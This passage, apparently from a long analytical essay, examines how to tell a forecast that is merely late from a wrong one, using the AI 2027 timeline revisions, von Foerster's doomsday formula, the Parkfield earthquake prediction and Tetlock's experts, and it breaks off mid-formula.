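The vaguest forecast has no time scale at all. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* shows that a hazard rate of 1/T, where T is the age so far, produces the rule associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which uses the same arithmetic as Lindy's law. Applied to a wait, the rule gives an even chance that the wait will continue for at least as long as it has lasted so far. After 26 years without the event, the median date is 26 years away, and after 31 years it is 31 years away, so the median date moves two years later for each year that passes.

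The paper argues against using this rule when we know something about the time scales. A new scientific journal, for example, faces one set of dangers in its first years and another over roughly a human lifetime, and the starting probabilities should account for both. Modis's forecasts had specific time scales, 13.4 and 38 years, so a defender who falls back on the scale-free rule has abandoned the forecasts.

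A stretch of years without the event can rule out average waits much shorter than itself, but it does little to distinguish a long average wait from a very long one. The probability of 26 empty years is 0.88 if the average wait is 200 years and 0.99 if it is 2,000 years, a difference of only a factor of 1.1.

### A date that jumps forward and drifts back

The date of the pile-up, where Modis's exponential series ends, moves too. Li and colleagues' model of random, shrinking waits has the same structure as the memoryless version of his forecast. They prove that the time left until the pile-up, measured in units of the current average wait, has the same distribution whatever has happened so far.

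With Modis's figures, the expected time left is the current average wait divided by 0.53. As long as the 29th milestone has not occurred, the average wait stays at 13.4 years and the expected time left stays at 25.3 years, so the predicted end date moves back a year every year. As soon as it occurs, the average wait drops to 6.3 years, the expected time left falls to 11.9 years, and the end date moves closer.

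| Moment | Expected date of the pile-up |
|---|---|
| 1995, after the Internet | 2020 |
| 2009, no new milestone | 2034 |
| 2021, no new milestone | 2046 |
| 2023, just before counting AI | 2048 |
| 2023, just after counting AI | 2035 |
| 2026, nothing since | 2038 |

In this model, a forecaster should move the predicted date later as years pass without the event, and one who kept it at 2020 until 2020 would be making a mistake. Somebody who saw only the 2009 and 2021 forecasts might still accuse the forecaster of changing the date to avoid being proved wrong. But the forecaster has to apply the same rule when the news is good, and has to lower the probability of the model itself as the date moves later, by the factors worked out above.

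The standard deviation of the time left before the pile-up is always 60 per cent of the expected time left. It stays at 15 years throughout the empty stretch and falls to about seven when AI arrives. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone planning with such a model should tie their plans to the current pace of progress and not to a calendar date.

### An event that is certain but has no expected date

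All these dates assume that the growth law is known exactly. In the software version of the model, the wait is 1/(εg), and a singularity occurs only if the growth exponent ε is above zero. Li and colleagues show that uncertainty about ε near zero makes the expected wait infinite, even for someone who is certain that ε is positive.

For example, suppose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and software initially grows at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, so g is 0.154 a month. ε has a one in two chance of being between 0.2 and 0.4, where the wait is 16 to 32 months. It has a one in four chance of being between 0.1 and 0.2, where the wait is twice as long, and a one in eight chance of being between 0.05 and 0.1, where the wait doubles again. Because the probability halves each time the wait doubles, each band adds the same amount to the average wait, about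 11 months. There are infinitely many bands, so the average wait is infinite.

If values of ε close to zero are not vanishingly unlikely, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The randomness of individual ideas alone would make that chance shrink exponentially.

As an illustration, Li and colleagues also use a more realistic spread of values, based on a published estimate that does not settle whether ε is positive. This gives a 74 per cent chance of a singularity at some point. If there is one, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The median is usable as a forecast here, unlike the mean.

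On these numbers, the probability at the start was 0.74 × 0.15, or 0.11, that the singularity would come but take more than five years, and 0.26 that it would never come. After five years without it, only those two cases remain, so the chance that it will ever come has dropped from 74 per cent to 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.26), or 30 per cent. After ten years it would be 18 per cent. For someone who still believes it will come, the median wait has grown from 17 months to about five more years.

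A forecaster can make the average wait finite by ruling out small exponents. If ε is at least 0.05, the wait in the simple case above cannot exceed 130 months, or just under 11 years. The forecast would then be refuted if the event had not occurred by the end of that period.

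## Telling a wrong model from a wrong date

A Bayes factor lowers our confidence in a forecast as a whole. To learn whether the event is merely late, we have to find out which part of the forecast failed. A growth-based forecast combines three claims:

- the driver grows as stated (the growth claim)
- growth in the driver brings about the event (the link claim)
- the event comes when the driver reaches a stated level (the level claim)

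In an invented example, a forecaster in 2010 expects electric cars to outsell petrol cars once batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. Batteries cost $800 in 2010 and the price halves every five years, so it reaches $100 in 2025.

If the price really halves every seven years, the date for reaching $100 moves to 2031. The error is already visible in 2015, when batteries cost $488 instead of the predicted $400. If manufacturers hit a floor at $200, the price never reaches $100. The yearly percentage fall distinguishes these two cases, which look alike at first. It stays the same in the slow case and shrinks as the price nears a floor.

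The growth claim can also be right even though the predicted event has not occurred. Perhaps buyers will switch only when the battery price falls to $50. Reaching that price takes one more halving, which puts the event in 2030, and sales should climb in the meantime as batteries get cheaper. Or perhaps buyers stay away because they have nowhere to charge a car, in which case sales will hardly respond to the price. In both cases the forecaster sees cheap batteries and no event in 2025, and can tell only from the early sales figures whether the forecast set the wrong price level or was wrong to link the event to price.

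For an exponential driver, the forecast date is

t = ln(X / x₀) / k

where X is the required level. If the true level is f times higher, the event comes ln(f)/k years later, however far ahead the forecast was. An error in k stretches the whole wait instead. If growth is 20 per cent slower than stated, a 20-year wait becomes 25 years and a 40-year wait becomes 50.

In both cases, changing one number repairs the forecast, and the repaired version should fit later data. If the forecast needs another change at each new check, the model is wrong.

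Some faults in a model that seem only to delay the predicted event actually rule it out. In the deterministic version of Li and colleagues' model of self-improving software, even a very short fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents capability from ever becoming infinite.

Modis's forecast resists this kind of diagnosis, because nobody can measure his driver, complexity, while a milestone is missing.

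### "Off on timing" and "almost right"

Forecasters have an obvious reason to blame the date, since doing so lets them keep their model. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic forecasts by 284 experts. He asked some of them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. The ratio of the two answers is a Bayes factor, which he used to calculate how far the outcome should change their minds. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their own answers implied they should.

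Experts whose forecasts had failed often said that they had been "off on timing" or "almost right". An expert who had expected Canada to break up, for example, could point out that Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and that they might well vote again. Other experts said that an outside shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their forecast had never been met.

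Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed these defences more than experts whose forecasts had come true. That is suspicious, because a forecast can narrowly succeed as easily as it can narrowly fail. If the experts had judged impartially how close each outcome was, the successful ones should often have said that they were almost wrong.

Still, some predicted events are only late. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path and predicted a return around the end of 1758. In November 1758, before the comet had been seen, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had delayed it. He calculated that it would pass closest to the sun within a month of mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, at the edge of his range.

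Clairaut said Halley's date was off, but he calculated the delay from a known cause and published a new date that could easily have been wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos set a similar test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He allowed scientists to protect a theory from a failed prediction by changing an assumption around it, provided that the change predicts something new and some of the new predictions succeed. He called a theory "degenerating" if its repairs only explain facts that people already knew.

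The same type of repair can pass this test in one case and fail it in another. Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the position he had given them. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain the orbit of Mercury, but nobody ever found it.

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked how much credit a successful prediction should earn. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he argued that a theory may survive a failed test if it already has "money in the bank", meaning earlier successes that would have been very strange coincidences if the theory were false. Predicting that it will rain at some point in April earns nothing, but naming the seven days on which it will rain earns a great deal. Meehl proposed a score:

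(1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

S is the range of results that could plausibly occur regardless of the theory, I is the range that the theory allows, and D is how far the result falls outside the theory's range. The two known gaps between the comet's visits differed by about 15 months, so suppose that it could have returned at any time in a 30-month period. Clairaut's two-month range then scores 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. A forecast that the comet would return at some point in those 30 months scores zero.

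D reduces the score gradually, so "almost right" can be a fair defence of a forecast with a narrow range. The defence "off on timing" gets no credit until the forecaster gives a new date and a limit on how late the event can be.

### A population formula that failed before its date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They reasoned that members of most species compete harder as their numbers grow, whereas people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might grow faster in percentage terms too. They fitted this idea to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

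N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent.

The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had an error of 5.5 years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that a fixed growth law was hopeless and that humanity should act on population growth. Von Foerster's paper does propose halving the birth rate, but it also says that the formula can predict doomsday to within about ten years, which we can check.

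In the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the date of infinity. The table compares the formula's values with rounded United Nations estimates. The last column gives the date of infinity that would make the formula match the recorded population.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, recorded | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, recorded | Date needed to fit |
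|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2021 |
| 1999 | 6.64 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.6% | 1.3% | 2030 |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% | 2037 |
| End of 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 billion | no finite value | 0.8% | 2049 |

In 1975 the formula was about 12 per cent too low, so a supporter could have argued that doomsday would come earlier than predicted. In 1999 it was 9 per cent too high, slightly more than its usual error, but by 2010 it was 56 per cent too high. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

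The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. The formula required it to keep rising. But the population was above the formula's curve by then, and slower growth did not bring it back to the curve until about 1994. In that year the formula gave almost exactly the right population but about twice the right growth rate. Someone who checked only the population would have found the formula most accurate then, a generation after its central assumption had failed.

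No single change of date can make the formula fit the record, because the date needed keeps getting later. It moved seven years later between 1999 and 2010, and another twelve by the end of 2026. The stated error extends to 2032, so the date alone cannot yet rule out the formula. But if the formula's population became infinite in 2032, more than 33 billion people would have to be alive today.

Von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the world's population from under 3 billion to infinity. They defended the extrapolation as short because it went only 4 per cent beyond a record of nearly 2,000 years. But the long record did little to support the predicted rise, which depended on people continuing to have large families as they grew richer and more numerous.

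### The late earthquake at Parkfield

Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with an average of 21.9. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh predicted the next one for about 1988. The official forecast gave it a 95 per cent chance of happening before 1993, and scientists installed a dense network of instruments to record it. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004.

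The narrow range depended on how Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake. They assumed it was due around 1944 and came ten years early, so they left it out when they fitted a straight line through the dates. That line gives 1988 for the next earthquake, with an error of about five years. Including 1934 gives 1983, which had already passed when they published. But if one earthquake can come ten years early, another can presumably come late. The five gaps between earthquakes, including 1934, have a standard deviation of about seven years. With so few gaps, the 95 per cent range for the next earthquake runs from the months after the 1966 earthquake to about 2010, which includes the actual date.

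Critics made related points before 2004. In *The Parkfield Prediction Fallacy* (1993), James Savage argued that the 95 per cent figure depended on the recurrence model being right and left out other plausible explanations of the earthquake dates. Yan Kagan argued in 1997 that the regularity could be a product of selection. California has many stretches of fault, so a few will have evenly spaced earthquakes by chance, and seismologists chose to watch Parkfield because its earthquakes looked regular.

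The driver in this case is strain, which builds up as the plates on either side of the fault move past each other. One version of the theory holds that the next earthquake comes when the fault has regained the strain that the last one released. Jessica Murray and Paul Segall tested this in 2002 with decades of ground measurements. They calculated that by 1987 at the latest, the fault should have regained the strain it released in 1966. The growth claim therefore held, but the level claim failed, because the next earthquake came at least 17 years after the fault reached that level.

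Shinji Toda and Ross Stein offered an "off on timing" defence in the same year. Two 1983 earthquakes near Coalinga, about 25 kilometres from Parkfield, had reduced the stress on the Parkfield section. They estimated that this lowered the chance of a Parkfield earthquake over the next ten years from 54 to 32 per cent, and that the effect wore off by about 1991. They acknowledged that this might explain the quiet 1980s but not the quiet 1990s.

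Toda and Stein also gave a 58 per cent chance of an earthquake between 2001 and 2011, and one occurred. By Lakatos's standard this counts in their favour, but the prediction was not very risky. If Parkfield earthquakes occurred at random, on average every 21.9 years, the chance of at least one in any ten years would be 37 per cent. The success favours their model over random timing by a factor of only about 1.6.

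Seismologists still disagreed after the earthquake. Bakun and colleagues reported in 2005 that it had broken the same stretch of fault as before and was about the same size. But it ruptured north-west, whereas the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had ruptured south-east, and it had no foreshock like those that came 17 minutes before each of them. David Jackson and Kagan argued in 2006 that the earthquake had not fulfilled the prediction, and that simpler models, in which Parkfield has no characteristic earthquake, explain the record about as well.

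Bakun and Lindh were right about the place and approximate size of the 2004 earthquake, and strain does cause earthquakes, but they were wrong that the fault produces them at regular intervals. The earthquake therefore doesn't vindicate their model as a whole. Calling it "late" assumes that it was due at a particular time.

### AI 2027 and its changing dates

A forecast with intermediate predictions lets people look for faults before the main date arrives. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from April 2025 onwards. In their scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. When they graded their own predictions for 2025, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

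Results for individual predictions differed widely from that average. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, compared with the 85 per cent predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the graph they had published. They later found an error in that graph, and growth was 104 per cent of the pace implied by a typical run of their model. The 66 per cent figure is the fairer grade for the forecast, because readers in 2025 saw the published graph.

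The estimated delay also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, and found that progress was at 58 to 66 per cent of the scenario's pace. The median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. A development due in January 2027 would arrive in about April 2028 at 58 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in about May 2027 at 84 per cent. An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favourable still and put events about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025.

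A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the average mixed up two different things. Most of the measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, concern the growth claim. The scenario's link claim is that AI will speed up AI research. Progress on the measure of that speed-up, called uplift, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is good evidence that the systems are useful, but it doesn't test whether they speed up research.

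The level claim was the least certain. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to estimate when AI will reach the "automated coder" stage, at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The original version based this estimate on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what length corresponds to that stage, or whether any finite length does. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter, which governs whether the task-length trend speeds up, could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

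In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways to set the level, using company revenue and coding speed. For the coding version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the gain (the amount above 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for the automated coder is around May 2028. Raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the date would move to 2030.

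All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, but the same few people chose the parameters for all of them. The AI Futures Project, where they work, concedes that existing views may have influenced those choices.

The next table shows how the two main authors' forecasts moved. AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each date is a median, meaning the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

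| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, scenario published | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the scenario came out, both men's medians were later than 2027 because many later dates were also possible. They had chosen 2027 because it was the single most likely year. In January 2026 several newspapers compared that most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look larger than it was.

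The median forecasts moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones during 2026, so the forecasters were not simply postponing a failed date. Some changes were based on data. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to 4 after new measurements. He also lowered the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, but this was a judgement, made because a new model had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the predicted date about six months earlier.

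By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. This grade is not strictly comparable with February's, because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The worst numerical error concerned public awareness of AI. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the authors suggested that perhaps they should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. That argument is sound, but it applied equally in April 2025, and removing measures after seeing the results will usually make a forecast look closer to schedule.

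The largest revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In February the speedup had been far behind it. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

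Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. If METR is right, the model was wrong about the growth rate, and the error made its dates too late. Progress has not stayed at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace either. If it had, correcting the scenario would only have required moving its dates later.

The new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall acceleration, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also adjusted their model after the fact, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The adjusted model's median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028. These predictions could easily be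 wrong and fall due soon, so they will test the adjustment within about two years.

Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on companies developing AI as fast as is technically feasible. The group stated this condition in advance, which is fairer than claiming afterwards that some condition had not been met, as Tetlock's experts often did. But the group would need to specify how large a slowdown voids the forecast, because otherwise almost any new regulation could excuse a missed date.

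### Choosing between a new date and a new model

The table assumes that someone recorded the driver, the required level and the expected early signs before the date passed.

| What the data show | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The driver grows at a steady rate, but slower or faster than stated | Growth rate | Rescale the remaining wait once, then hold the new rate fixed |
| The driver's growth rate falls when the model says it should hold or rise, as with world population | Growth curve | Withdraw the date and fit a different curve |
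| The driver is on schedule and early signs of the event increase with it | Required level | Name a new level and the date on which the driver will reach it |
| The driver has passed the required level and the early signs do not respond | Link between driver and event | Reject the forecast, even if the driver keeps growing |
| The event arrives as described but outside the stated range, as at Parkfield | Timing model | Keep the supported part of the mechanism and widen the range |
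| Each new check requires another change of date | The model as a whole | Accept no further repair until a new prediction has succeeded |
| Nobody can measure the driver apart from the event, as with Modis's milestones | Impossible to locate | Judge the forecast as a single claim, using Bayes factors |

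## What small, steady progress shows

Modis reported in 2022 that five milestones were missing. He conceded that many smaller ones had occurred, though none comparable to the Internet, and concluded that growth was following the logistic curve. This reasoning includes two separate claims, that small advances do not make up for the missing milestones and that they are what we would expect to see in a slowdown.

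The first claim is sound. On the exponential curve, the five milestones would have added 5.65 units of complexity, compared with about 0.07 for the Internet. Anyone who counts smartphones, gene editing and social media as the missing growth has to argue that together they added nearly 80 times as much complexity as the Internet. The second claim doesn't follow, because small advances are common whether growth is speeding up, holding steady or running out.

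### Three readings of small advances

Small advances may add up to the predicted growth without any single large one, just as a population grows one birth at a time. If each advance raises capability by a fixed percentage and advances arrive at a steady rate, capability grows exponentially. If they arrive ever faster, it can grow hyperbolically.

Small, steady gains may be bringing a technology closer to a threshold. Suppose a machine is useful only if it completes 20 steps in a row without a mistake. At 90 per cent reliability per step it finishes 12 per cent of its jobs, at 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. Customers would see a machine that hardly ever worked begin to work most of the time, even though its reliability per step had risen by only nine percentage points.

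Small, steady advances may be what remains when large ones run out. Astral Codex Ten cites the airspeed record as an example. Each type of engine improved in small steps until it reached its limit and a better type replaced it. After the last replacement, the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to develop another type of engine.

| Small advances are | What the record should show | What would count against this |
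|---|---|---|
| the growth itself | The total keeps to the forecast curve | The total falls below the curve |
| steps towards a threshold | The driver keeps to schedule and near misses become more common | The driver passes the required level and nothing changes |
| what remains after the large ones | Each advance adds less or costs more, and the total slows | The total keeps its pace without growing effort |

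All three readings predict plenty of small advances between 2009 and 2021, so the fact that they occurred has a Bayes factor close to 1. To choose between the readings, we need to know how fast the advances came, how much they added up to and what they cost.

### Why early data fit both curves

The obvious check is whether the total is still growing exponentially or has begun to bend. Suppose a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling. The exponential that it resembled at the start is then higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p), so the gap between them, as a fraction of the logistic, is

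p / (1 − p)

An exponential curve is 11 per cent above the logistic curve it initially resembles when the logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, 33 per cent above at a quarter and 100 per cent above at half. Modis suggests that most people would stop confusing the two curves when the gap reaches 15 per cent, which happens at 13 per cent of the ceiling. By then, a quantity following the logistic curve can grow less than eightfold before reaching the ceiling.

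Real data make the bend harder to see. A gap of 15 per cent is no larger than a typical yearly shock to the price of solar modules. A forecaster also has to estimate the original exponential from the data, and a lower fitted growth rate can hide part of the bend. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, although cumulative production had by then reached about 20 per cent of the logistic's ceiling. Even that ceiling applied only to one set of extraction methods, since hydraulic fracturing later raised yearly US output to new records.

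In principle, the growth rate gives an earlier signal, because a logistic's percentage growth falls in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. If a quantity doubles every two years at first, its doubling time is still only 2.3 years at 13 per cent of the ceiling, and it reaches half the ceiling just five and a half years later. The slowdown is therefore hard to detect when a warning would be most useful, which helps to explain why so many plateaus have not come when predicted. Modis's small milestones were an even weaker guide, because he never added them up.

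### How many advances reveal acceleration

Telling a steady rate from a rising one is a different problem, and small advances are surprisingly good evidence for it. In October 2026 Li and colleagues calculated how many advances an observer has to see. Each advance in their model multiplies capability by 1 + h. Under steady progress, advances arrive at a constant average rate. Under accelerating progress, every advance also multiplies the arrival rate by e^ℓ, where

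ℓ = ε · ln(1 + h)

and ε is the growth exponent from their model of self-improving software, set at 0.39 for illustration.

The observer records the waits between advances. After k advances, the logarithm of the accelerating rate exceeds that of the steady rate by kℓ, and the evidence in a single wait grows roughly with the square of this difference. Later waits are therefore far more informative than early ones. Adding up k²ℓ² over n waits gives about ℓ²n³/3, so doubling the number of advances yields eight times as much evidence. Li and colleagues show that for small ℓ the observer reaches an error rate of α when

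n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability α. If the error rate is 5 per cent for both false alarms and missed accelerations, z is 1.645 and the numerator is 3.19.

If each advance doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.270, and n is 7.6. If each advance adds 10 per cent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, and n is 28.6. The formula is only approximate at these sizes, and the exact requirements are 9 and 30.

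| Each advance adds | Advances needed, formula | Advances needed, exact | Average time if progress is accelerating | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 28.6 | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold |
| 100% | 7.6 | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold |
| 900% | 3.4 | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold |

An observer needs more small advances than large ones to detect acceleration, but small advances come so much more often that they reveal it sooner. At the starting pace Li and colleagues assume, a 10 per cent advance arrives about every 19 days and a doubling every four and a half months. Someone who counts 10 per cent advances detects the acceleration 5.6 months before the model's singularity on average, compared with 1.7 months for someone who counts doublings.

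Great milestones are a poor way to detect acceleration. In Modis's 2022 table, each milestone on the exponential curve raises the logarithm of the rate by about 0.746, and the same test would need about five milestones to detect acceleration. At most one has occurred since 1995. The small advances that Modis set aside could have shown much earlier whether the rate was accelerating, if somebody had dated them consistently.

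Real observers have a harder task than the one in the model, who knows the starting rate and the exact size of ℓ and begins counting when acceleration begins. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many advances, though they have not proved it. If ℓ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of advances is enough. The 5 per cent error rate applies only to a single test made after a number of advances chosen beforehand. Somebody who repeats the test after each new advance will raise false alarms more often.

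The model also treats advances as independent, equal in size and always positive, and leaves out limits on computing power and data. Most importantly, it assumes that the observer sees each advance when it happens and recognizes it as one. OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 shows how hard it is to recognize advances. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and a day later OpenAI withdrew three after somebody found a sign error. An observer could count 722 advances, 719, 372 or only the few that changed what other mathematicians do.

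### How often technologies jump

Modis's dismissal also assumed that a great milestone would stand out from the small ones. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), researchers at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at how often technologies make sudden leaps. They measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

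Researchers examined 38 trends from 21 case studies, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. Twenty of the trends had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. Twelve trends (32 per cent) had at least one century-sized jump that was also robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. Only 1.4 per cent of new data points were jumps of this kind.

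AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these rates are loose upper bounds for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of these would count as large and robust under a stricter procedure, which would lower the rate from 24 to 8 per cent.

Even the trends in the AI Impacts sample averaged only about one large, robust jump per thousand years of record. At that rate, a given trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in the 12 years from 2009 to 2021. We should therefore expect smooth progress in any single technology over that period, whether or not history as a whole is accelerating. On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, and smaller gains made up the rest.

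Some of the most important inventions in the study caused no jump. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in telecommunications performance (bandwidth multiplied by distance) between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the rise of the Internet. Penicillin caused no such jump in the trend for US deaths from syphilis. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. Someone who searched these records for jumps would have found nuclear energy but missed the Internet, though both are among Modis's standard examples of milestones.

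Whether progress counts as a jump can also depend on the growth curve it is compared with. If growth is expected to be linear or exponential, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship made 11 jumps from 1637 to 1876, each equal to between ten and 100 years of expected growth. It made none if growth is expected to be hyperbolic. A forecaster who assumes hyperbolic growth will therefore see ordinary progress where one who assumes linear or exponential growth sees a series of breakthroughs.

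### One large idea that looks like many small ones

Progress can look smooth without coming from many small discoveries. A previous study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which algorithms were responsible.

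Researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from moving to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a predicted combined gain of 21.7 times. The measured gain was only 7.9 times, because the improvements overlap.

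But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy accuracy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for balancing model size against training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the team could reconstruct.

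A few large ideas produced most of the gain, but it arrived gradually. Developers' computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, and each increase got more out of the Transformer, a design published in 2017. The efficiency of a series of modern Transformers rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, even if nobody discovers anything new, but the same series has a constant twofold advantage over a standard Transformer.

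These figures are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to vastly larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues still fall short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they leave out everything after 2023. Their exact percentages could easily change, but in their measurements the advantage does grow with scale.

This weakens Modis's second claim considerably. The Transformer appeared in the middle of the years he described as having only small milestones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea can look modest at small scale, so an observer in 2017 could reasonably have ranked the Transformer among the minor advances. A year after dismissing those years, Modis counted the technology built on the Transformer as a milestone equal to the Internet.

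### A straight line for AI

For AI since 2023 we have continuous records, not just lists of advances. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

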